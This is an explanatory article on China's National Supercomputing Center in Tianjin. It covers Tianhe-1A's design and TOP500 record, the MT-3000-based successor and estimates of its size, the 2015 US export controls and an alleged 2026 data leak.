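# The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin: Its Machines, US Export Controls and AI Computing

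## What is the Tianjin centre, and how did Tianhe-1A become the world's fastest computer?

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin (国家超级计算天津中心, or NSCC-TJ) is a Chinese state computing centre in the Binhai New Area, the port and industrial district of the northern city of Tianjin. It provides time on its supercomputers to universities, companies and government departments. The machines come from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in the southern city of Changsha. One of them, Tianhe-1A, was the fastest ranked computer in the world in November 2010 and got most of its speed from graphics processors made by the American company Nvidia. The United States placed the centre under export controls in 2015. The centre's later main system uses the MT-3000, a processor designed by NUDT.

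### Founders, funders and the division of roles

China's Ministry of Science and Technology approved the centre in May 2009. It was the country's first national supercomputing centre, and five more followed in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi, according to Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019). On 9 June 2009 the Binhai New Area and NUDT agreed to build it together, along with a chip design centre and a software engineering centre. Pang (2009), in *中国首台千万亿次超级计算机“天河一号”研制成功*, published in Tianjin Daily, named the ministry, the Binhai New Area and NUDT as the investors. Local planners expected the 10,000-square-metre site to create an information industry with a yearly output above 10 billion yuan, which helps to explain why a district government paid for a supercomputer.

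Central government research grants also helped fund the machine. *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2011), the NUDT designers' main description of the hardware, credits the 863 Program, a state programme for high technology. Meng, the centre's head of applications, put the ministry's spending on that programme's supercomputing project at 940 million yuan, with more than 1 billion yuan of matching money from other sources (*Development and Collaboration of NSCC-TJ*, slides from about 2013). The project began in 2006 and covered other computers besides Tianhe-1A, so these sums set only a loose upper bound on what the machine cost the state.

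NUDT is therefore a founder of the centre, an investor in it and its supplier. Their daily roles are easier to separate. NUDT designs and builds the Tianhe computers in Changsha, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The centre houses them, finds clients, helps them adapt their programs and trains users. It has its own engineers and its own director, who was Liu Guangming in the years of Tianhe-1A. NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) likewise describes the university's computing college as the developer and the Tianjin and Changsha centres as the places of deployment. The division is somewhat less clear for the newer machine, which *Tianhe Supercomputer Tops World Ranking Again* (2025), from the local development zone, TEDA, attributes to NUDT "in collaboration with" the centre and other institutions.

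### Peak performance, LINPACK and accelerators

Engineers rate a supercomputer by how many floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part) it completes per second. A gigaflop is a billion of these operations per second, a teraflop is a trillion, and a petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15). Peak performance is a theoretical figure, calculated by multiplying the operations each processor can finish in one clock cycle by the number of cycles per second and the number of processors. No program can exceed this figure, so TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* likens it to a speed of light. The TOP500 is a list that has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993.

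TOP500 ranks computers by their measured speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. Owners run the benchmark and submit the result. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires LU factorisation with partial pivoting, which fixes the work at about ⅔*n*³ operations, and arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64). Owners may choose *n* and tune the software. For Tianhe-1, the predecessor of Tianhe-1A, *n* was 2,240,000, according to TOP500's *Tianhe-1*. The run therefore needed roughly 7.5 × 10^18 operations and must have taken about 3.7 hours at the recorded 563.1 teraflops.

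LINPACK is a relatively easy test because its problem is very regular, so processors spend most of their time on arithmetic and comparatively little waiting for data. Programs in everyday use run far less efficiently. *TH-1*, a 2010 paper on the first machine by Yang, Liao and colleagues at NUDT, puts the typical efficiency of real applications on large parallel computers at around 5 per cent of peak.

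The same paper explains why NUDT turned to accelerators, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, can run an operating system and any existing software, but it uses a lot of electricity per calculation. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw images, do much more arithmetic per watt and were already cheap and widely available. On LINPACK, the American machine Jaguar, which used only CPUs, achieved 253 megaflops per watt, while IBM's Roadrunner, which paired CPUs with accelerators, achieved 443. Nvidia made a similar argument for Tianhe-1A, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Powers China to Get Fastest Supercomputer*. It said a CPU-only machine as fast as Tianhe-1A would need more than 50,000 CPUs and over 12 megawatts, compared with Tianhe-1A's 4.04 megawatts. Nvidia had an interest in a high estimate, but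 scaling Jaguar up to Tianhe-1A's speed gives a fairly close figure of about 10 megawatts.

### From Tianhe-1 to Tianhe-1A

NUDT began work on the Tianhe series in 2005. It designed its own accelerator, the FT-64, tested it in 2006 and evaluated a 1,024-node prototype in 2007. (A node is one of the many small computers that make up a large one.) But the university bought the chips for the full-sized machine. Tianhe-1, which it announced in Changsha in October 2009, had 2,560 compute nodes with two Intel Xeon CPUs each, and 2,560 ATI-branded graphics cards from AMD. The machine had a peak speed of 1.206 petaflops and reached 0.563 petaflops on the LINPACK benchmark, which put it in fifth place in November 2009. It was installed in Tianjin afterwards, between the end of that year and 2010.

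In August 2010 NUDT upgraded the system to meet the centre's requirements, changing most of the original design. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-1A, had 7,168 compute nodes, each with two Intel Xeon X5670 CPUs and one Nvidia Tesla M2050 GPU. (The TOP500's later account mistakenly gives two GPUs per node, perhaps because each blade held two nodes and so had four CPUs and two GPUs, as Meng's slides show.) Tianhe-1A also had 1,024 service nodes, where users logged in and compiled their programs, with 2,048 NUDT-designed FeiTeng-1000 processors. The machine filled 140 racks and took up 700 square metres.

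Tianhe-1A's peak speed is the combined peak of its Xeon processors and GPUs. Each Xeon has six cores running at 2.93 gigahertz, and each core can complete four FP64 operations per cycle, so each Xeon peaks at 70.3 gigaflops. NUDT gives a peak of 515 gigaflops for each GPU.

- GPUs: 7,168 × 515 gigaflops = 3.69 petaflops
- CPUs: 14,336 × 70.3 gigaflops = 1.01 petaflops
- Total: 4.70 petaflops

The GPUs thus supplied about 78 per cent of the peak. The sum matches the official figure of 4.701 petaflops without the FeiTeng chips, so that figure does not include them.

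NUDT's larger contribution was the interconnect, the network that carries data between nodes. Tianhe-1 had used InfiniBand, a commercial product. For Tianhe-1A, the university designed two chips, one to connect each node to the network and one to route traffic through it. It arranged the links as a "fat tree", in which capacity grows towards the trunk so that distant nodes can exchange data without a bottleneck. Each link carried 160 gigabits per second, counting both directions, or about twice the rate of common commercial networks, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. The new network carried more data but did not reduce latency, the delay in sending it. NUDT reported 1.57 microseconds, slightly more than the 1.2 it had quoted for InfiniBand in the older machine, though the two measurements may not be strictly comparable.

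### Why LINPACK reached only 55 per cent of the peak

Tianhe-1A achieved 2.566 petaflops on LINPACK, or 55 per cent of its peak. Some accounts mistakenly give Tianhe-1's figure of 47 per cent. The November 2011 TOP500 table, which Parallel.ru reproduces, shows how Tianhe-1A compared with its rivals.

| Machine | Accelerators | LINPACK (petaflops) | Peak (petaflops) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
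| K computer, Japan | none | 10.51 | 11.28 | 93% |
| Jaguar, United States | none | 1.76 | 2.33 | 75% |
| Tianhe-1A, Tianjin | Nvidia GPUs | 2.57 | 4.70 | 55% |
| Tianhe-1, Tianjin | AMD GPUs | 0.56 | 1.21 | 47% |
| Nebulae, Shenzhen | Nvidia GPUs | 1.27 | 2.98 | 43% |

The machines with GPUs are all at the bottom. A GPU works fastest on data in its own memory, and on Tianhe-1A that memory was only 3 gigabytes, while the node as a whole had 32. Most of the matrix therefore had to move in pieces over a comparatively slow link between CPU and GPU, and the arithmetic units stood idle during any transfer that the programmers could not overlap with other work. The GPU also sits idle if the CPUs in a node get slightly too large a share of the work, because it is much faster and finishes early.

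NUDT's work on Tianhe-1 gives some idea of where the losses occur. *Optimizing Linpack Benchmark on GPU-Accelerated Petascale Supercomputer* describes a method that adjusts the split between CPU and GPU as the program runs, and a software pipeline that overlaps data transfers with calculation. With both, a single compute element reached 70 per cent of its peak, 3.3 times the speed achieved with the vendor's library. The full machine reached less than 50 per cent. This suggests that roughly 30 percentage points were lost inside each element, and another 20 or so in getting thousands of elements to work together. NUDT did not publish an equivalent breakdown for Tianhe-1A, but the two machines had the same basic structure, so the causes were probably the same.

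### First place, and what clients did with the machine

In November 2010, Tianhe-1A became the first Chinese system to top the TOP500 list. It displaced Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and pushed Nebulae, in Shenzhen, from second place to third, according to TOP500's *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking of Worlds Top 500* (2010). Japan's K computer took the lead seven months later, in June 2011, and by that November it was four times as fast as Tianhe-1A.

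By then the centre had begun to look for users. In April 2012 it announced that the machine was in wide use (Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Supercomputer Tianhe-1A in Wide Use* (2012)), and Meng's slides from about a year later report more than 410 research groups and companies as users. Basic science made up 38 per cent of users and biomedical research 20 per cent. Oil exploration, which most descriptions of the machine mention first, accounted for 2 per cent, though its share of computing time could have been larger. One seismic program reconstructs rock layers from the echoes of sound waves. It ran on 85,860 of the machine's Intel cores, nearly all of them, to image an area of 2,600 square kilometres to a depth of 5 kilometres.

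Some of the other documented work was on a similar scale:

- Simulations of plasma in magnetic fusion reactors, connected with the international ITER project, used up to 50,000 cores.
- The Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Beijing simulated 50 years of ocean circulation in 600 hours.
- Peking University's software for turbulent flow handled a grid of 14,336 points in each of three dimensions, nearly 3 trillion in all. Meng linked the result to aerospace, shipbuilding and climate research.
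- A Shanghai institute searched for compounds against epilepsy and then tested candidates in mice.

It is less clear how much of this depended on the GPUs, because many of the figures in the slides refer to CPU cores only. The best evidence that scientists could use the GPUs is a model of the atmosphere based on the shallow-water equations, which treat air or water as a thin layer over the globe. On 3,750 nodes, the model ran at 126 teraflops with the CPUs alone and at 809 teraflops with the GPUs, a third of those nodes' peak. That is a very good result by NUDT's own standard for real applications, which was 5 per cent of peak.

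The slides also list aircraft and spacecraft design among the users' fields, consistent with the 2009 plans, which included developing aerospace equipment. *China shuts down space supercomputer damaged by shockwaves of deadly Tianjin blasts* (Chen, 2015) described the machine as part of the country's space programme.

The centre's later client figures are hard to reconcile. Zhang Ting, an engineer there, said it had more than 1,600 clients by the end of 2017 and ran about 1,400 tasks a day (Xinhua's *China's supercomputer Tianhe-1 serves 1,600 clients* (2018)). Two years later, Zhang gave figures of nearly 6,000 customers and 10 billion yuan in economic benefits for companies (CGTN's *A decade of benefits from supercomputer Tianhe-1* (2020)). The number of customers may have more than tripled on an ageing machine, but it is more likely that the centre changed what it counted, perhaps by including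 customers of its cloud services. Neither report explains how the centre calculated the economic benefit.

### The 2015 explosion and the machine's later years

On the evening of 12 August 2015, a hazardous-goods warehouse exploded in the port of Tianjin, 1.5 kilometres from the centre. The blast broke windows, brought down parts of the ceilings and bent the gate of the machine room. The computer kept running because the builders had reinforced that room. Liu Guangming, the director, went there straight from the office after the second blast and found the signal lights still on (Liu, 2015, *Tianhe-1 Supercomputer resumes after Tianjin blast*). Staff switched everything off half an hour later as a precaution. The explosion had also damaged the buildings for cooling and power supply, which the 4-megawatt machine cannot run for long without (Xinhua, 2015, *Supercomputer resumes service after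 Tianjin blasts*).

An inspection found faults on two disks, and the director said that no user would lose data. Operators restarted the system at about ten in the evening on 15 August and had it fully working the next day, although Xinhua dated the return of service to 17 August. The outage lasted between three and five days. It showed that the centre, six years after its founding, had become part of the district's ordinary infrastructure as well as a research facility. Tianjin's finance, commerce and weather departments lost data services, and 33 administrative and business platforms of the Binhai New Area had to be restored. The centre had more than 300 client organisations at the time, including universities and banks, according to Shanghai Daily's *China's supercomputer Tianhe-1 intact but shut down after blasts*.

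It is uncertain whether Tianhe-1A still runs. The last firm sign of activity is the daily workload that Zhang reported in January 2018, since the anniversary figures from 2020 cover the whole decade. The cost of electricity is a reason to retire it. Tianhe-1A delivered 0.635 gigaflops per watt, while the most energy-efficient system in TOP500's June 2026 rankings delivers 73.28, so the same calculation would use over a hundred times as much electricity on Tianhe-1A. The centre may have kept some racks for old programs, but the full system is unlikely to still be in service.

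### How far was it a Chinese achievement?

American companies designed every chip that counted towards Tianhe-1A's 4.70 petaflops. NUDT's own CPU did supporting work, and even that chip used an American instruction set, SPARC V9. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who introduced the LINPACK benchmark and helps compile the TOP500, told Xinhua that China still lagged behind the United States in processors but that the machine's interconnect was state of the art (Xinhua's *中国超级计算机全球最快* (2010)).

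Tianhe-1A's interconnect was a real advance, but the machine would probably have ranked first without it, because it had more than 7,000 GPUs when most large American machines still relied on CPUs. Nebulae provides a rough comparison. It combined similar Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs with commercial InfiniBand and reached 43 per cent of its peak. At that efficiency, Tianhe-1A would have scored about 2.0 petaflops, still ahead of Jaguar's 1.76. NUDT's network and software may together have added half a petaflop.

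But the decision was NUDT's, and making it work took skill. The university had worked on accelerators for five years, and its programmers had got over three times as much performance from AMD's chips as AMD's own software did. Tianhe-1A is best described as a Chinese system built with American processors. Its designers were not satisfied with this. In the same 2011 paper, Yang and colleagues announced that the next Tianhe would use domestic FT-2000 processors, partly for "system autonomy". Washington restricted what the centre could buy four years later.

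## What replaced Tianhe-1A, and is it Tianhe Xingyi?

The Tianjin centre's successor to Tianhe-1A is the Tianhe new-generation system, which uses NUDT's own MT-3000 processor. Tianhe Xingyi is very probably a different machine, and belongs to another centre, in the southern city of Guangzhou. People confuse the two because of a third name, Tianhe-3. It unofficially refers to NUDT's exascale computer (one capable of at least an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second), which writers have placed in both cities.

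### What stands in Tianjin and what stands in Guangzhou

The National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou unveiled Tianhe Xingyi on 6 December 2023, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out new-generation supercomputer* (2023). Lu Yutong, the Guangzhou centre's director, said it outperformed Tianhe-2, the NUDT machine the centre had run since 2013. The centre mentioned a domestic architecture and "high-performance multicore processors", according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023), but did not give the machine's speed or name the chip.

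The best evidence about Tianjin is a procurement notice from 2023, which The Next Platform, a supercomputing trade publication, printed in translation. The buyer wanted to test wind-field software on a Chinese computer with MT-3000 processors and planned to order 360,000 node-hours (a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour). According to the notice, Tianjin's host systems were Tianhe-1A and the "Tianhe new generation system", and the newer system had MT-3000 nodes. No other centre could then provide that processor, so the buyer planned to purchase from Tianjin without competing bids.

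The notice is good evidence for the chip and the city, because the buyer's case for buying without competition depended on both. It is weak evidence for the size of the machine, because the order would have kept 1,000 nodes busy for 15 days or 100,000 nodes for less than four hours. The notice also counts an "E-level verification system", an exascale prototype, as part of the new system. It shows that the centre still had Tianhe-1A on its books in 2023, five years after the last workload figures.

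Later announcements are consistent with the notice. In November 2024 the Tianjin centre reported that the new-generation Tianhe had again come first in the big-data category of the Green Graph500 (China Daily, *Tianhe supercomputer tops big data ranking again*, 2024). TEDA wrote in 2025 that the centre had used the machine for materials and weather research. But NUDT has also named Changsha as a place of deployment, so the name may refer to a design installed more than once. The ranking does not show how large the machine is, because it measures how many links of a large network a computer can follow per second per watt, and a small machine can score well on that ratio.

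*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan et al., 2026) describes the MT-3000 processors in a machine it calls the "Tianhe new-generation supercomputer". *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) calls a machine with the same processor Tianhe-3. The two names probably refer to the same computer, or at least to the same design. Neither paper's hardware description includes a city, so the papers are more useful for identifying the chip than the site.

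The centre's training slides for users, which mention a 2021 prize and so date from that year or later, include a table of the centre's resources that lists no MT-3000 machine. It lists Tianhe-1, several Intel clusters, some GPU nodes and a "3F" system of 5,000 nodes with 64-core Chinese FeiTeng processors. The 3F system's login name is TH-3F, which plausibly stands for "Tianhe-3, FeiTeng". An early Tianhe-3 prototype used a 64-core FeiTeng chip that The Next Platform rates at 614 gigaflops. If the 3F system uses the same chip, its peak is about 3 petaflops, less than Tianhe-1A's 4.7. So for many ordinary users, the replacement for Tianhe-1A may at first have been a set of fairly modest machines, with the MT-3000 system available on request.

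### How Tianhe-3 came to be placed in Guangzhou

In November 2023 The Next Platform published a ranking that included rumoured Chinese machines and listed Tianhe-3 as being in Tianjin. Three months later it corrected the location to Guangzhou. It reasoned that Guangzhou had just unveiled a new Tianhe, called Xingyi, when the industry was expecting Tianhe-3, so Xingyi was "very likely" Tianhe-3's nickname.

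The article then identified the MT-3000 as Xingyi's processor. That claim came from the publication's launch-day report, which called it "our own extrapolation" and relied mainly on the procurement notice. But the notice places the processor in Tianjin and excludes every other centre.

The theory also conflicts with the Guangzhou centre's own description. Press reports in December said Xingyi had double the performance of Tianhe-2. The Next Platform took this to mean about 200 petaflops, far below an exaflop, and concluded that something had been "lost in translation". The Chinese text suggests an even more modest claim. In Tencent News' *(Bilingual)远超“天河二号”!新一代国产超算系统“天河星逸”在广州发布* (2023), the centre claims a multiple of Tianhe-2's "general-purpose CPU computing capability", along with its network, storage and application services. The original Tianhe-2's CPUs supplied only about 6.8 of its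 54.9 petaflops, with accelerators supplying the rest, so a machine could double the CPU figure and still have a small fraction of an exascale system's performance.

Two points support The Next Platform's account. The notice describes the situation before the Guangzhou launch, so Guangzhou could have received MT-3000 chips afterwards. The article also credits NUDT and the Guangzhou centre jointly with a projection for a larger MT-3000 machine, which would link Guangzhou to the chip if the attribution is right. But Guangzhou has not said that Xingyi uses the MT-3000, and its emphasis on general-purpose CPUs suggests a different kind of computer. On current evidence, Xingyi is a Guangzhou machine with an unknown processor, and the MT-3000 system is in Tianjin.

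### How the MT-3000 works

Tianhe-1A lost much of its speed moving data between separate CPUs and GPUs. The MT-3000 combines both kinds of processor on one chip. NUDT described the chip in a 2022 paper, and The Next Platform quotes the paper's abstract.

The chip's general-purpose zone has 16 CPU cores, which run Linux at 2 gigahertz and manage the work. Its acceleration zone runs at 1.2 gigahertz without an operating system and has four clusters, each with 24 control cores. Each control core directs 16 accelerator cores, so the chip has 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores in total.

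A control core gives all 16 of its accelerator cores the same instruction, and each of them applies it to different numbers. According to Lu and colleagues, every accelerator core has three units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Engineers count this as two operations, so the peak of the accelerator cores is:

1,536 cores × 3 units × 2 operations × 1.2 billion cycles per second = 11.06 teraflops

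NUDT gives the chip's FP64 performance as 11.6 teraflops. The missing half a teraflop presumably comes from the control and CPU cores. NUDT also reports 45.4 gigaflops per watt, which implies that the chip draws about 256 watts.

The memory has several layers. Those closest to the arithmetic units are the fastest and the smallest.

| Memory | Size | Which accelerator-zone cores share it |
|---|---|---|
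| Scalar memory | 64 kilobytes | one control core |
| Array memory | 768 kilobytes | one group of 16 accelerator cores |
| Global shared memory | 6 megabytes | one cluster |
| High-bandwidth shared memory | 48 megabytes | one cluster |
| Main memory (DDR4) | 32 gigabytes | one cluster |

A calculation begins on the CPU cores, which can access the shared and main memory of all four clusters and divide the data among them. To multiply two large matrices, for example, Lu and colleagues' program copies a block of the first matrix from main memory into a cluster's global shared memory. It then loads smaller pieces of the block into the scalar memories and matching pieces of the second matrix into the array memories. The accelerator cores multiply and add, and the results go back to main memory. The MT-3000 programmer has to plan this copying, most of which an ordinary CPU does automatically, and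 has to fetch the next pieces while the cores are still working on the current ones. Accelerator cores cannot read another cluster's memory, so the CPU cores handle any exchange between clusters.

Main memory is the chip's weak point. Lu and colleagues put its actual bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017. (The Next Platform gives 204 gigabytes per second for each cluster, but eight standard DDR4 channels supply almost exactly that, so the figure probably covers the whole chip.) At 120 gigabytes per second, the chip receives 15 billion 64-bit numbers every second but can carry out 11.6 trillion operations, so a program has to use each number in about 770 operations to keep the chip fully busy.

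LINPACK can come close to this because its data grows with the square of the number of equations, more slowly than its work. Many weather and fluid simulations use each number only a few times before discarding it, so they will run at a small fraction of the peak.

NUDT tested the design on a prototype of 1,024 nodes with one chip each. The prototype had a peak of 11.88 petaflops and ran LINPACK at 82.1 per cent efficiency (rounded to 80 in the abstract), or about 9.75 petaflops. That is nearly four times Tianhe-1A's result, with a seventh of the nodes. A single chip reached 90.1 per cent, so efficiency fell by eight percentage points when about a thousand were joined. The designers projected about 75 per cent for a machine of 100 cabinets. The Next Platform describes a layout of 256 chips per cabinet, which would give such a machine a peak of about 297 petaflops.

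### How large is the full machine?

Neither NUDT nor the Tianjin centre has published a speed for the full system. The most widely repeated estimate, 2.06 exaflops, comes from The Next Platform, which mistakenly treated 11.6 teraflops as the chip's LINPACK result and divided it by the efficiency of 90.12 per cent to get a peak of 12.87 teraflops.

The prototype's stated peak contradicts this. It is 11.88 petaflops, which is 1,024 times 11.6 teraflops, whereas 1,024 times 12.87 would be 13.18 petaflops. The chip's design contradicts it too, because the accelerator cores supply about 11.06 teraflops. The 16 CPU cores would have to supply the other 1.8, but The Next Platform itself credits them with only about 0.14.

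The number of chips is also uncertain. The Next Platform calculated that 160,000 chips at 12.87 teraflops each would match a rumour that Tianhe-3 had a peak of 2.05 exaflops and scored 1.57 on LINPACK. With the correct peak per chip, 160,000 chips make 1.86 exaflops, and they would need an efficiency of 85 per cent to score 1.57 on LINPACK. That is higher than the efficiency of the much smaller prototype, although efficiency normally falls as machines grow. The Next Platform's total of 2.06 exaflops is therefore an extrapolation from the rumour and does not independently support it.

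Han and colleagues are better placed to know, since they used the machine to simulate how radiation and heat age the steel of nuclear reactor vessels. They describe Tianhe-3 as having more than 110,000 nodes, up to 11.5 teraflops per node and a theoretical peak of 1.6 exaflops. These numbers do not agree. At 11.5 teraflops each, 110,000 nodes make 1.27 exaflops. Reaching 1.6 exaflops would take about 139,000 nodes, which is unlikely to be what "more than 110,000" means. Perhaps the 1.6 figure is the rumoured LINPACK result of 1.57 exaflops, rounded up and relabelled as a peak, but this is a guess.

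| Basis of the estimate | Nodes | Peak per node (teraflops) | Total peak (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT's prototype | 1,024 | 11.6 | 0.012 |
| Largest run by Han and colleagues | 8,192 | 11.5 | 0.094 |
| Their minimum node count | 110,000 | 11.5 | 1.27 |
| Their stated peak | about 139,000 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Rumoured peak | about 177,000 | 11.6 | 2.05 |

The runs used between 256 and 8,192 nodes. The program ran 29.4 times as fast on 8,192 nodes as on 256, close to the ideal of 32. The runs establish that a machine with at least 8,192 MT-3000 nodes exists, with a peak of at least about 94 petaflops. They do not confirm that the remaining nodes exist, but using a small share of a machine is not suspicious in itself, because the same team used only 16,384 of the 107,520 nodes of New Sunway, another Chinese exascale computer.

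About 1.3 exaflops is the most defensible single figure for Tianhe-3, because it is based on a node count that the machine's users published. At 75 per cent efficiency, the machine would score about 0.95 exaflops on LINPACK, just short of the usual threshold for an exascale computer. It is also unclear how much of this hardware is in Tianjin rather than Changsha.

### Why there is no official figure

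According to Tom's Hardware, China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 around 2021, after the United States added several Chinese supercomputing organisations to a trade blacklist. Chinese national laboratories stay off the list even if they run LINPACK while testing a new system, according to The Next Platform (2025). NUDT very likely has a LINPACK result for its large machine and has chosen not to release it.

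The Guangzhou centre has disclosed just as little. Its TOP500 record lists Tianhe-2A (the upgraded Tianhe-2) and a small relative of Tianhe-1A, but not Xingyi. Tianhe-2A still ranked 31st when it last appeared, in June 2025.

China's domestic ranking does not supply the missing information. Notebookcheck reported that the top system on the 2024 list dated from 2023 and reached 487.94 petaflops with 15,974,400 CPU cores. That is about 30 gigaflops per core, while an MT-3000 has a peak of 7 gigaflops per core, so the top system is almost certainly not the Tianjin machine.

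In June 2026, a Chinese computer called LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan's 1.809. It uses only CPUs and has a peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine is in Shenzhen, and *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) names the Shenzhen centre and a Shenzhen company as its designers and builders, with partners. Its chief designer was Lu Yutong, who had presented Tianhe Xingyi in Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026).

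LineShine's core count implies 45,360 processors with a peak of about 60 teraflops each, five times that of an MT-3000. NUDT would need about 236,000 MT-3000s to match LineShine's peak. Experts told Reuters that the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing (Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026)). If so, Shenzhen had a reason to publish its result. Tianjin lacks that reason because its older, slower machine would be less impressive.

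LineShine kept first place in the TOP500 in November 2026, and China had 18 systems on the list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). A system now needs at least 2.857 petaflops to make the list, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), so Tianhe-1A, at 2.57, would no longer qualify, while NUDT's 1,024-node prototype easily would. TOP500 (2026) noted that "no other big system from China was reported", so the full Tianhe new-generation system is missing from the list, unless it is far smaller than the estimates suggest.

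## Why is the centre under US export controls, and what have they changed?

The United States put the Tianjin centre under export controls in February 2015 because it believed China was using NUDT's Tianhe machines for nuclear weapons work. It has not published the evidence. The controls made it much harder for the centre to buy American chips and sped up a move to NUDT's own processors that was already under way.

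### The 2015 listing

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added four Chinese organisations on 18 February 2015 in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015): the Tianjin centre, its counterparts in Changsha and Guangzhou, and NUDT. The Bureau wrote that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that both machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a legal term that covers research on nuclear weapons as well as their design, testing and maintenance.

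Officials could list an organisation if they had "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it had acted against US interests or posed a significant risk of doing so. They did not have to prove it. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

Since that day, anyone sending the centre an item "subject to" the US export regulations has needed a licence. The category covers American goods, software and technical information, including ordinary office computers as well as advanced processors. The requirement applies whether the centre is the buyer, a go-between or the final user, and none of the usual exceptions apply. Even a replacement Nvidia card for Tianhe-1A needed a licence. The Bureau said it would review applications case by case, a milder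 policy than the presumption of denial it set for seven Pakistani and Emirati names in the same notice.

The requirement applies only to new supplies. The centre could keep using the Nvidia GPUs it already had, and goods already in transit when the requirement took effect could still be delivered. A listing does not freeze an organisation's money, forbid foreign scientists to work with it or cover openly published research. In 2015 the requirement also did not cover many chips that foreign companies made abroad, a gap the US government closed in 2022.

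### Evidence of military use

The Bureau named two machines and three cities in a single sentence of its nuclear finding and did not specify where the nuclear work took place, so the finding is not specific to Tianjin. Outsiders cannot check it, and the details may be classified. The finding is plausible, because China stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and, like other nuclear powers, has since had to rely heavily on simulation.

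The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) repeats the finding and adds stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles to the uses of computing facilities at listed organisations. That passage does not single out Tianjin either, and it follows a sentence about organisations added to the list in 2021.

NUDT's role is much better documented. It is a military university that co-founded and supplies the centre, so the armed forces can easily get computing time there. It is less clear how much they use, because NUDT also has access to Tianhe machines in Changsha, its home city, and could do its most secret work there.

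The centre's known clients include aircraft and spacecraft designers. On its website, the centre lists aerospace alongside biomedicine, weather forecasting and astronomy, and claims nearly 10,000 client institutions and more than 20,000 computing tasks a day, according to *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026) from the aviation site Fliegerfaust. Aerospace work may be civilian or military, and engineers use similar airflow simulations for airliners and missiles. Until 2026, the public evidence was that the builder was military, that clients worked in fields with both civilian and military uses, and that the US had issued a finding without the supporting facts.

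### The alleged data theft of 2026

On 6 February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted sample files on the messaging service Telegram. It claimed to hold more than 10 petabytes of data (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and linked the files to NUDT, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China and the airliner manufacturer COMAC. The claim reached a wide audience in April, when CNN published Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The article described the Tianjin centre, the apparent source of the data, as serving more than 6,000 clients, but CNN could not verify where the data came from.

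Marc Hofer, a cybersecurity researcher who writes the NetAskari blog, examined some of the samples and judged them genuine. The most striking was a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition, marked secret for ten years. According to NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, the simulated targets included bunkers, an aircraft carrier and a HIMARS truck, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has recently acquired.

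The security company SpyCloud also examined the samples and reported in its *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) that screenshots pointed to the Tianjin centre specifically and that most of the files concerned defence research. The files included a manual for a computing cluster called HPC1 and a folder on the shape and radar visibility of flying-wing aircraft. Some files in that folder referred to the X-47B, an American stealth drone. Chinese engineers had used the X-47B as a test case in research they published in 2025, so these references are weaker evidence of secret work than they may seem.

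Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the files were "exactly what I would expect to see" from the centre. That supports the claim, but a competent forger would also have tried to match what experts expect, and real documents could have come from a client's computers instead of the centre's. SpyCloud's screenshots make both explanations less likely but do not rule them out.

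PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that the security researcher known as vx-underground was more doubtful. vx-underground had never seen the name FlamingChina in many years in the field, and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost between $43,000 and $150,000 a month. The unfamiliar name proves little, because sellers of stolen data often change names. The cost estimate assumes that the holder pays for commercial storage, which a criminal might avoid.

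The reported prices also seem inconsistent, which Fliegerfaust treated as a reason for scepticism. SpyCloud reported a price of 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, for the full set and converted this to about $320. Hofer reported $3,000 just to see a list of the files, and CNN's experts mentioned hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access. Part of the conflict may come from an arithmetic error. If $320 was the price of one Monero, 10 would have cost $3,200, close to Hofer's figure for the list.

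The volume is harder to accept. The person behind the account told Hofer that the copying took about six months, as NetAskari, in *NSCC hack*, reported. Ten petabytes is 8 × 10^16 bits, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the transfer would have needed:

8 × 10^16 bits ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5.1 billion bits per second

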